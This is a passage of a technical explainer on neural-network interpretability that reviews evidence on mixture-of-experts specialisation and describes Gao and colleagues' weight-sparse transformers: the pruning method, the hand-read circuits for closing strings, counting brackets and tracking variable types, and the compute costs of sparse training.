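There is some evidence that this design makes individual neurons easier to interpret. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy models with experts were more monosemantic than dense ones at a comparable loss. The experts formed around coherent features when the initial weights favored it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers to detect it from the activation of one neuron, then two, and so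 on up to 64. If a classifier does nearly as well with one neuron as with 64, the concept has something close to its own neuron.

Single neurons in experts were consistently better detectors than single neurons in dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, did better than a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Scores were also higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25 per cent.

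The comparison somewhat favours the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and kept the best, and they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Because the router has already done part of the sorting, a neuron may separate the remaining examples well without being a good detector on ordinary text. The neurons could still be easier to interpret in practice, since an expert never processes the other tokens, but the scores don't show that the neurons alone are responsible for the separation.

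Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts have narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most and asked it to describe the expert's role. Another model used the description to distinguish passages that strongly activated the expert from passages that activated others, usually with a score above 0.8 out of 1. For 30 experts, they also wrote new sentences based on the descriptions. Each expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the expected word in its own sentences, and the router did not choose it for 80 per cent of the sentences written for other experts.

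This seems to conflict with Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts in the same OLMoE model cover many unrelated topics. But Lasy and colleagues studied what leads the router to choose an expert, not only where the expert contributes most. A description based on 20 extreme passages can be accurate for those passages but leave out most of what the expert does elsewhere. An expert may be especially active on one task and less active on many others. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

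Other evidence counts against specialisation by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine areas, such as mathematics, law and the humanities, and found the experts with the most routing weight in each. For each pair of areas, they divided the number of top experts on both lists by the number on either list. This ratio averaged about 0.87 across three models. With eight top experts per area, sharing seven gives 7/9, or 0.78, and sharing all eight gives 1, so most pairs of areas had nearly the same list. By default, they recorded the router's choice at the last token of each question, which could exaggerate the overlap if the questions end in similar ways.

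Wang and colleagues suggest that these shared experts handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less active ones handle subject knowledge. The shared experts could still have narrow tasks, because an expert that completes phrases after "and" would be active in every subject. Removing experts would be a firmer test than describing them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites a study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which switching off selected experts reliably changed a model's behaviour. It also cites evidence that functions arise from many experts working together across layers, in which case a single expert would be only part of a module.

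### Using labels to decide what each part learns

Separate wiring did not reliably produce separate functions in any of these experiments. Specialisation became stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, when groups had to compete for inputs, or when a penalty limited the information they shared. Even then, researchers had to find out afterwards what each group had learned. They can instead use labels to assign each group a function before training.

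Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses labels to control which weights learn from which data. Rossigneux and Haroun describe it as using a data-dependent mask to stop some of the gradients. Suppose a developer wants to keep chemistry in one block of neurons. The whole network helps to predict the next token of a chemistry text, but when the program updates the weights, the mask sets the gradient to zero everywhere outside the block, so only the block learns from that text. In Sparse Competitive Modules, by contrast, the group that responds most strongly to an input learns from it.

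Golechha and colleagues note that a developer can use this approach to remove an ability later by removing the part of the network that learned it. How completely this removes the ability depends on the labels. If some chemistry texts lack the label, the rest of the network can learn chemistry from them. It can also learn skills used in chemistry, such as arithmetic, from other texts. The developer must also know in advance which functions to separate, and a label for chemistry does not divide the rest of the network.

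## The main experiment: language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues limited how many connections a language model could have and left the placement of those connections to training. They did not specify the boundaries of modules or what each one should do. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

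Gao and colleagues first trained a language model in which almost every weight is exactly zero. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they used a program to search the model for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They ran the same search on dense models and compared the circuit sizes.

### The model and its data

Gao and colleagues used a transformer much like GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and process up to 256 tokens at a time. A model of this size has about 400 million weights, including those that are zero.

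The researchers trained the models only on Python code generated by two larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens were especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. The researchers included the simple part hoping that clear circuits would appear in smaller models, but they did not test whether it made a difference. They trained some of their smaller models on the simple part alone.

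The researchers made several changes to the usual design so that a zero would mean "nothing here". One was to replace LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses to rescale the stream before each attention or MLP block, with RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of all the channels. If four channels hold 4, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the average of 1 gives 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the empty channels are no longer zero. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which is 2 here, and gives 2, 0, 0 and 0. Its scaling factors can also be merged into the next weight matrix without adding any nonzero weights.

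Each attention head has only 16 channels, compared with 64 in GPT-2. All the channels in a head share one attention pattern, so a larger head makes more channels read from the same tokens. Gao and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that smaller heads are more monosemantic, but smaller heads also run less efficiently.

They also added a *bigram table*, which holds one number for every pair of tokens and adjusts the prediction according to the latest token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights in their sparsest models. None of the entries has to be zero, but the table is still easy to read because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens. Without it, the model would have to use some of its few nonzero weights to memorise which token usually follows which.

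Finally, the models have mild activation sparsity. At every node location, the program keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Of the four values 0.2, −3, 1 and 0.5, only −3 would remain. The rule applies to what each block reads from the residual stream and writes to it, but not to the stream itself. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

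### Keeping only the largest weights

Because gradient descent cannot minimise L0, Gao and colleagues limited it directly. After every update by AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent, they kept a fixed fraction of the entries in each weight matrix, those largest in absolute value, and set the rest to zero. The fraction was the same for every matrix, including the one that turns tokens into their starting vectors, and the biases were sparse too.

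The table uses invented numbers to show one update to a matrix of nine weights, only three of which can be nonzero after the update. Each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron.

| | Before | After the AdamW update | After keeping the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.05, −0.1 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0, −0.6, 0 | 0.3, −0.7, 0.02 | 0.3, −0.7, 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, 0, 0.2 | −0.04, 0.1, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |

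Neuron 3's only weight grew from 0.2 to 0.25 but was still set to zero, because neuron 2 gained a new connection with a weight of 0.3. Whether a weight is kept therefore depends on how large it is compared with the rest of its matrix.

The removed weight can come back, since the program still calculates gradients for all nine entries. But it starts again from zero, and a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest nonzero weight in the matrix. Gao and colleagues believe that their method does not explore arrangements of connections as efficiently as it could, and this requirement may be part of the reason.

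Neuron 3 now has no input, so it is a *dead neuron*, one that contributes nothing. To make this less likely, the program leaves every neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights. The researchers are not sure they would use this rule again. The rule raises the loss and may preserve useless neurons, which would make a random sample of neurons look less readable.

Training starts with a dense model. The number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays constant. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The gradual reduction gives every connection a chance to grow before the limit becomes tight. It helped only when the size of the updates rose in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. With a hundredth of the weights,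 the updates are ten times as large. Capping the size of the gradients was also essential for stable training.

A bug made the token vectors and biases go from dense to sparse abruptly in the middle of training instead of gradually. Fixing it made the results very slightly worse, so Gao and colleagues left it in.

They also tried an older method that replaces L0 with a smooth estimate that gradient descent can lower. On a small language task, it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity than keeping only the largest weights did.

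### Twenty tasks with two answers

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each one, the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. The prompts come in pairs, one for each answer. For closing a string, the two prompts differ only in whether the string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The tasks fall roughly into four kinds:

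| What the model has to work out | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of statement it is in | 8 | A colon follows "while True", but a new line follows "return True" |
| An earlier variable's name or type | 4 | A variable that started as a set takes ".add", and one that started as a string takes "+=" |
| Which quotation mark or bracket is open | 3 | A list inside another list closes with "]]", and a simple list with "]" |
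| Other conventions of Python | 5 | A loop over two variables uses "enumerate", and a loop over one uses "range" |

A circuit passes if its average loss on the task is at most 0.15. It would have a loss of 0.15 if it always gave the right answer a probability of 86 per cent. Guessing, with equal probability on both answers, would produce a loss of 0.69.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

The search program gives every node an on-off switch. An eight-layer model with 2,048 channels has about 180,000 nodes if its MLPs are four times as wide as the stream, as in GPT-2. Turning a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. Each switch has the same setting for every token of every prompt in the task, so one circuit has to account for the whole task. Gao and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that find a different circuit for each example.

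Nobody could try all the combinations, so the program learns the settings while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each switch has a number between −1 and 1 and is on if the number is positive. A small change in the number usually leaves the switch where it was, which gives gradient descent no slope. The program therefore uses the real on-off setting to run the model, but calculates gradients as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. It lowers the sum

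task loss + c × number of nodes kept.

The search for a good value of c starts at 0.0001. At that value, keeping a node is worthwhile only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than 0.0001.

The program then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just meets the target of 0.15. A circuit's predictions are often too confident or not confident enough, so the program also fits one number to rescale the output scores and another to shift them. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this last step is justified in general.

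The result depends heavily on settings such as c. An automatic search ran pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task, which comes to 5,120 runs for one model on all 20 tasks. Results were generally poor in the early runs and became far better in later ones. The tuned method found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

The circuit found also depends on what replaces a removed activation. A common alternative to the average is *activation patching*, which uses the activation from the other prompt in the pair. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but different pairs use different names. The nodes that carry the name have the same activation in both prompts, so patching them changes nothing and they look unnecessary. Replacing them with an average removes the name, which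 shows that the model needs them. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

A circuit's size is the number of edges (nonzero weights) between its remaining nodes. The overall score is the geometric mean of the circuit sizes over the 20 tasks, so that one very large circuit does not dominate. For example, circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have an ordinary average of 370 but a geometric mean of 100.

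Gao and colleagues released the weights and circuits of their sparse models. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a ready-to-run copy of one of these models. The group's public code omits the pruning program, but a later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, provides its own version.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues took a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss and varied the task loss that the circuits had to reach. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Lower target losses required more edges in both models.

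The factor of 16 is an average, so the advantage on individual tasks could be very different. A factor of 4 on ten tasks and 64 on the other ten would give the same result. In the researchers' chart of sparse models of various sizes, the average circuit has roughly 500 to 4,000 edges at the standard target. The string-closing circuit that they drew in full is much smaller, with nine edges, and they chose it partly because it looked simple.

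These circuits are sufficient by construction, because the search keeps only those that still do the task when everything else is off. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues left the rest of the model running and replaced only the circuit's nodes with their average values. Performance on the task collapsed, and removing larger circuits hurt it slightly more.

The collapse suggests that the model has no second, independent mechanism for the task. It does not show that the circuit is specific to that task, since other behaviours may rely on the same nodes. It also does not show whether the nodes compute the same thing in the full model as they do when the rest of the model is frozen, which is the main doubt the replication raises.

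### Why fewer weights should give smaller circuits

In a dense model, spreading a concept over many channels costs nothing. Suppose one neuron detects whether a string began with a double quotation mark, and three later neurons need to know. If the information travels on one channel, one weight writes it and three read it. If it is spread evenly over ten channels, ten weights write it and 30 read it, but each weight can be smaller:

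| | One channel | Ten channels |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 1 | 0.32 |
| Sum of squares (L2 penalty) | 4 | 4 |
| Nonzero weights (L0) | 4 | 40 |

The three neurons receive the same signal in both arrangements. The number of nonzero weights is fixed, so the 36 used by the second arrangement are unavailable for other functions. The program is also likely to set these weights to zero, because it ranks weights by size and 0.32 ranks below 1. The method therefore favours the concentrated version.

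A circuit found by pruning should shrink for the same reason. The part of the model that handles the quotation mark has four edges in the first arrangement and 40 in the second.

A model that is not allowed to spread concepts across neurons needs more neurons to keep them separate. Gao and colleagues therefore made the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, so each neuron has fewer connections. Adler and Shavit's limit on computing with shared neurons does not rule out this approach.

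If concepts become more concentrated, each channel should be close to zero most of the time and occasionally large. Gao and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high for values distributed this way. The kurtosis of the final residual stream rose as they reduced the number of nonzero weights, and also as they made the model larger. But some concepts, especially in harder tasks, were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

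### What the comparison controls for

A weak model might have small circuits because it does less. To control for this, the sparse and dense models were matched on pretraining loss, and all the circuits had to reach the same task loss. The correlation between the sparse and dense models' losses on individual tokens was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starts. The sparse model therefore does not seem to reach the same average loss by predicting different tokens well.

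A sparse model has to be much larger in total than a dense one to reach the same loss, so some of the difference in their circuits could come from the extra neurons. A study of activation sparsity shows how to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of size. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories. In one of them, each layer had 8,192 MLP neurons, but only eight could be active on any token. They asked a language model to describe what activates each of 100 random neurons, and then to use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new passages.

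| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 57% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 61% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 67% |
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 87% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The sparse model scored 26 points higher than the dense model of equal loss. Width alone accounts for about 6 of those points, which is within the margin of error, and activation sparsity accounts for the other 20.

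In the nearest equivalent for sparse weights, Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights constant and allowed fewer to be nonzero. The circuits became smaller, so width cannot be the whole explanation. But the models also became less capable, so this comparison, unlike the main one, does not control for loss.

Counting edges also favours sparse models to some extent. Suppose two circuits each have 20 channels feeding 20 neurons. In a dense model, all 400 possible connections count as edges, while in a sparse model perhaps 20 of them are nonzero. The sparse circuit is easier to draw, but it has just as many nodes. Many of the 400 edges may also do nothing useful, like the interference weights that Turner and colleagues found in a small dense model. The search removes nodes rather than edges, so these edges are counted as long as the nodes at both ends remain. Gao and colleagues agree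 that removing edges directly would be better. Doing so might narrow the gap, but some of it would probably remain, since *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third.

The choice of tasks also limits the results. Gao and colleagues chose simple, unambiguous behaviours in a language with strict rules, and part of the training text was designed to be repetitive. We can't infer from a factor of 16 on closing brackets what the factor would be for summarising an argument. They tuned the pruning separately for the dense and sparse models, which makes the comparison fairer than using the same settings for both. But each reported circuit is the result of a long search for a small circuit, and that search may work better on one kind of model than on the other.

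*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows more clearly how much depends on the search for circuits. Sheng and Fu used the same method of keeping the largest weights to train models with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Their models were much less sparse than those in the main experiment, with between 25 and 90 per cent of the weights at zero. They compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model that had 75 per cent of its weights at zero. The circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, in some cases hardly more than chance, but a great deal when compared by their ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had equal scores, and the overlap between heads fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

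Circuit size was more consistent. When Sheng and Fu ranked models with different training histories by the relative size of their circuits, repeated searches for the most compact kind of circuit gave the same order. This is mildly reassuring for a result that concerns only size, although they did not rank dense models against sparse ones in this test. It is less reassuring for treating one particular circuit as the mechanism.

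### Size as a stand-in for understanding

A circuit with 50 edges can still be hard to understand if nobody can tell what its nodes represent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that compactness does not capture everything people mean by "interpretable", and in one of their experiments a second measure moved in the opposite direction from compactness.

A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off, because the explanation doesn't have to cover its exact value. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced every node in their circuits with a switch between two levels, retrained the circuits, and measured how much the task loss rose. Many circuits still worked. Among models of the same total size, the loss generally rose less in those with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger, so the sparsest model is not necessarily the most readable by every standard. The results were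 noisy, however, and some nodes that failed the test were still understandable, such as one with three levels for being outside a list, inside a list, or inside a list within a list.

### Small circuits without modules

Gao and colleagues describe the circuits for different tasks as disentangled, and their evidence is that each one is compact. But compact circuits can still overlap. For example, two tasks could each have a circuit of ten edges and share eight of them. Removing either circuit would then probably damage both tasks.

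A weight-sparse model also may not be structurally modular, because limiting the number of weights does not ensure that the neurons form groups with few connections between them. The circuit score does not measure whether such groups exist, because it counts the edges inside a circuit and ignores those that lead out of it.

The necessity test measures how much removing a circuit damages that circuit's own task. To show functional specialisation, a test would also have to show that the other 19 tasks stayed intact. Removing each of the 20 circuits in turn and measuring performance on all 20 tasks would show which circuits have distinct jobs and which depend on the same parts. This would be similar to the search for double dissociations by Saha and colleagues.

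The tasks also cover little of the network. Even if twenty circuits of 4,000 edges each had no overlap, they would use only 80,000 weights, less than a tenth of the 900,000 nonzero weights in the sparsest models. OpenAI says large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

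## Case studies: three circuits read by hand

To check whether people could understand their small circuits, Gao and colleagues read three of them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose three that looked simple.

Pruning had found a circuit for each task but left in a few nodes that had almost no effect on the task loss. The researchers removed these, described the remaining nodes in words and tested the descriptions by activation patching. For example, if a node represents the type of quotation mark, giving it the value from a single-quote prompt should make the model more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

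According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the string-closing circuit comes from an older model with 118 million weights, including zeros. That model's training differed somewhat from the published method and used several levels of weight sparsity at once. The other two circuits come from a model with 475 million weights.

### Closing a string

In the simplest of the three tasks, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening mark and the bracket before it form a single token, `("` or `('`.

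In Gao and colleagues' diagram, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects double quotes and another detects single quotes. Together they set the values of two residual channels (which the paper's text also calls neurons). One channel is a "quote detector", which is positive on both `("` and `('`, and the other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive on `("` and negative on `('`.

An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so it always gives more attention to a token that opened a string. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens after `print("hello world`. The query is 8, so each token's score is 8 times its key, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to that score.

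| Token | Detector (key) | Classifier (value) | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |
| `("` | +1 | +1 | 8 | 99.9% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |
| `world` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |

The head's output is the attention-weighted average of the values, or about +1 here. A positive output favours `")`. If the string had opened with `('`, the key and the attention would be the same but the value would be −1, so the output would be about −1, favouring `')`. The string's length makes little difference. With 200 tokens instead of four, the opening token would still receive 94 per cent of the attention.

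Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way on their task. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a separate four-layer sparse model has a similar circuit.

They also checked parts of the explanation on ordinary Python code. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised it by 0.000147. A constant therefore accounts for about 82 per cent of the query's contribution, and the rest presumably varies with the text.

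The channel that receives the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. This is a hand-picked example, and some other nodes in the circuit were less consistent. The mechanism described here does not fully explain the near-zero values outside strings. A token after the closing quote would still attend to `("` and copy its value, so something else in the model presumably cancels the signal.

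### Counting brackets

The bracket task is harder. The model has to close a flat list such as `[5, 3` with `]` and a nested list such as `[[5, 3` with `]]`. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" about how it does this.

The token `[` writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 adds these up to form its value, which is therefore high at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same attention and the output is a plain average:

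depth signal = sum of the values at all tokens ÷ number of tokens.

A head in layer 4 turns this signal into a choice between two answers. The signal sets the head's query, so a larger signal gives higher attention scores. The head also has an *attention sink*, which absorbs attention as if there were an extra token with nothing to copy. If the scores are well below the sink's score, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. If they are well above it, the head writes a positive value and the model predicts `]]`.

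For example, suppose the value is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the second head's score is 200 times the depth signal, and the sink's score is 16. If we treat the text as a single token when comparing the two scores, the head switches at a depth signal of 16/200, or 0.08.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Attention to the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
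| Flat list | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 3% | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | over 99.9% | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 98% | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 64 | 0.031 | under 0.1% | `]` (wrong) |

The circuit gets ordinary lists right, but it measures how common opening brackets are in the text, not how many are still open. An extra opening bracket anywhere earlier raises this signal, and extra tokens of other kinds lower it. With two opening brackets, the signal falls below 0.08 once the text is longer than 25 tokens.

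### Mistakes predicted from the circuit

Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict both kinds of error, then tested for them. They placed a comment with an unmatched opening bracket above a flat list, and the model closed the list with `]]`. They also lengthened nested lists, up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the unpruned model's probability of correctly answering `]]` fell along with the depth signal, and `]` became the more likely answer.

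These predictions are the best evidence in the case studies. The pruning program searched for a circuit that did well on ordinary task prompts, not one that matched the full model's mistakes on unusual prompts. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found that a pruned circuit can do a task differently from the full model, but such a circuit would be less likely to predict the full model's errors.

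If the head takes a plain average, adding text without brackets before a nested list should do as much harm as adding elements to it. Extra brackets in a comment should also help the model answer correctly on a long nested list. In the last row of the table, four more opening brackets would raise the signal to 6/68, or 0.088, and restore the correct answer. A general difficulty with long lists would explain the original failure but give no reason to expect this recovery.

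In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar capability, and conclude that the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse models. This suggests that studying sparse models could help find failures in dense models, which are much harder to interpret.

Different mechanisms can fail on the same input, so the shared failure does not establish that the dense models count brackets in the same way. Averaging is at least plausible in a dense model. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studied heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and whose attention scores depend only weakly on content. The combined output of several such heads in the first layer was close to a linear summary of the surrounding text. To connect this with the bracket result, someone would have to find a similar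 head in one of the dense models and show that changing its output changes how the model closes lists.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test than mean ablation. Researchers swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, such as the quote-type values from two different double-quoted strings, and replace supposedly irrelevant activations with values from random text. If the explanation is right, neither change should hurt performance. Mean ablation is easier to pass because averages remove all variation. In early experiments, circuits performed much worse with random values than with averages. Swapping supposedly equivalent activations preserved performance on some tasks but not on others.

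### Merging redundant parts

The bracket circuit described above is simpler than the one the pruning program found. In the pruned circuit, attention in layer 3 also wrote to the channel that holds the depth signal, and the last MLP layer processed the output of the layer 4 head before it reached the prediction. To simplify the description, Gao and colleagues removed both parts and rescaled the signals from layers 2 and 4 to compensate.

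Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can hide superposition, making a circuit look cleaner than it is. Suppose layer 2 writes 1 to a channel at every `[`, and layer 3 writes 1 to the same channel at every `[` and every `{`. In a task without curly brackets, the two contributions are identical, so deleting the second and doubling the first changes nothing. The simplified circuit would not show that the channel also carries information about curly brackets.

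They therefore tested the two removed parts on ordinary Python, where any extra information is more likely to matter. They replaced each part's output with a linear function of a signal already in the circuit, and compared the damage with the damage from setting the output to zero.

| Part removed | Rise in loss if set to zero | Rise in loss with the linear replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's contribution to the depth signal | 0.004 | 0.0007 |
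| Last MLP layer's output | 0.000269 | 0.000058 |

The figures are in nats per token. In both cases, the replacement avoided about four fifths of the damage, so most of what these parts contribute is redundant. Gao and colleagues think layer 3 mainly amplifies the signal from layer 2. One of its heads seems to repeat the bracket count, while another copies the earlier result. The remaining fifth of the damage is unexplained and could include some of the information that rescaling hides.

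### Tracking a variable's type

In the third task, the code creates a variable named `current` as either a set (`current = set()`) or an empty string (`current = ""`). Several lines later, the name appears again and the model has to predict what follows, which is `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

The later `current` can easily attend to the earlier one because the two tokens are the same. But the earlier token cannot hold the variable's type, because `set()` comes after it and tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones. The model therefore needs to connect the name to the type at a token that comes after both.

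Gao and colleagues believe that it does this with two heads:

1. At `set()` or `""`, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies in the name `current`. That token's residual stream now holds both the type and the name.
2. At the later `current`, a head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key. It finds the token that now carries the same name and copies the type from it.

The first attention head copies the variable's name to the position that holds its type, and the second uses the name to find that position.

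This circuit, which uses four query-key channels and three value channels, is only partly understood. Gao and colleagues describe the broad route the information takes but do not explain every activation along it. The variable has the same name in every prompt, so the task does not test whether the circuit can keep several variables apart. A direct test would define one variable as a set and another as a string, then ask about each. OpenAI describes partial explanations of this kind as "predictive of model behavior", but the published attacks target only the bracket circuit.

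### Finding a circuit without knowing its task

For all three circuits, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, and a program had discarded most of the network before they began reading. It would be more useful to start from the weights and discover what a model does, because researchers can't test for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

Gao and colleagues estimated how hard this would be by counting all the edges between each circuit's main components and the rest of the network, including those the circuit does not use.

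| Circuit | Components | Edges connected to them | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | 10 |
| Counting brackets, as described | 6 channels | 283 | 47 |
| Counting brackets, parts left out | 48 neurons, 11 attention channels | 1,217 | 21 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | 14 |

The string circuit uses nine of its 41 edges. A person could examine the other 32 one by one, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any examples of the task. They think this may be difficult for the variable circuit and would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit. The full bracket circuit has 1,500 edges, although the simplified drawing shows only four.

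These numbers are still small compared with a dense model's. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, a single MLP neuron has 4,096 edges, more than twice as many as the whole bracket circuit has parts.

The unused edges suggest that these components also have other functions. An edge inside the circuit may also have several functions, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026).

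Three circuits chosen for their simplicity also don't show how many of the 20 could be explained this well. One researcher could read the other 17 in less than a month at a day each, though harder circuits would probably take longer. Trying to read all of them, and reporting failures as well as successes, would give a much better estimate of how often small circuits are also understandable.

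## Scaling: what sparse training costs and how far it has gone

The string and bracket circuits come from models that can do little besides continue simple Python. To see how the method might work in more capable models, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse models of many sizes and compared each model's pretraining loss with the average size of its circuits on the 20 tasks.

### What makes circuits smaller

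They varied the total number of weights (including zeros), the number of nonzero weights and the amount of training text. The last column of the table gives the results of replacing each node with an on-off switch.

| Change | Prediction | Circuits | Reducing nodes to on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller | Usually harder |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller | Usually easier |
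| More training text | Better | Usually larger | Not reported |

At a fixed total size, a developer has to give up capability to get smaller circuits. Making the model larger eases this trade-off. Gao and colleagues widened the layers without adding more layers. With the same number of nonzero weights, the wider models predicted better and had smaller circuits.

A wider model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights. There are 84 ways to place three nonzero weights in a 3×3 matrix and 7,140 ways to place them in a 6×6 matrix, including the original 84. The larger model can therefore compute everything the smaller one can, and much more. Each neuron also has fewer connections, which helps explain why the circuits shrink.

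Gao and colleagues express this choice as the number of bits needed to record which weights are nonzero, which grows roughly as

number of nonzero weights × log(total number of weights).

If one weight in ten is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight. If the model becomes 100 times larger but keeps the same number of nonzero weights, one in 1,000 is nonzero, and recording the positions takes 11.4 bits per nonzero weight. The positions then carry 2.4 times as much information, in a model with 100 times as many weights to process. Bits are only a rough guide to capability, but this suggests diminishing returns.

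Training on more text improved prediction but generally enlarged the circuits, so it did not ease the trade-off. Gao and colleagues do not explain why the circuits grew. Developers usually make language models more capable by increasing both model size and training data, but in these experiments, only increasing model size also made the circuits smaller.

Larger models do better on both circuit size and the on-or-off test, but having fewer nonzero weights improves only circuit size. Perhaps a node with few connections has to convey more through its exact value. The values in some attention channels grow steadily through a text, so that a head favours recent tokens. A person can understand such a channel, even though an on-or-off value couldn't replace it.

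These trends are more reliable than the exact figures. Gao and colleagues ran many of the experiments at different times with slightly different settings, and they warn that numbers from different charts are hard to compare.

### Where the compute goes

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. If a dense model took a day to train, a comparable sparse one would take from about three months to almost three years on the same hardware.

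The software that Gao and colleagues used processes zeros like any other number. Multiplying by zero requires no work in principle, but current hardware makes zeros difficult to skip. Language models run on GPUs, chips that do most of their arithmetic in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The GPU copies a block from its main memory to a small, fast memory on the chip, multiplies it and writes back the result.

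A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered evenly, each block has about 33 of them and hardly any block is empty. The GPU therefore has to load and multiply nearly every block, although almost all the entries are zeros.

The GPU's ordinary cores can process the nonzero weights one at a time, but they are much slower than its Tensor Cores. On NVIDIA's H100, the Tensor Cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and all the other units together about 60 trillion. Going by these figures alone, the ordinary cores should finish sooner once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below 1 per cent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory is slow. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, the ordinary cores could speed up the work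 by a factor of at most about 60, even if fetching took no time.

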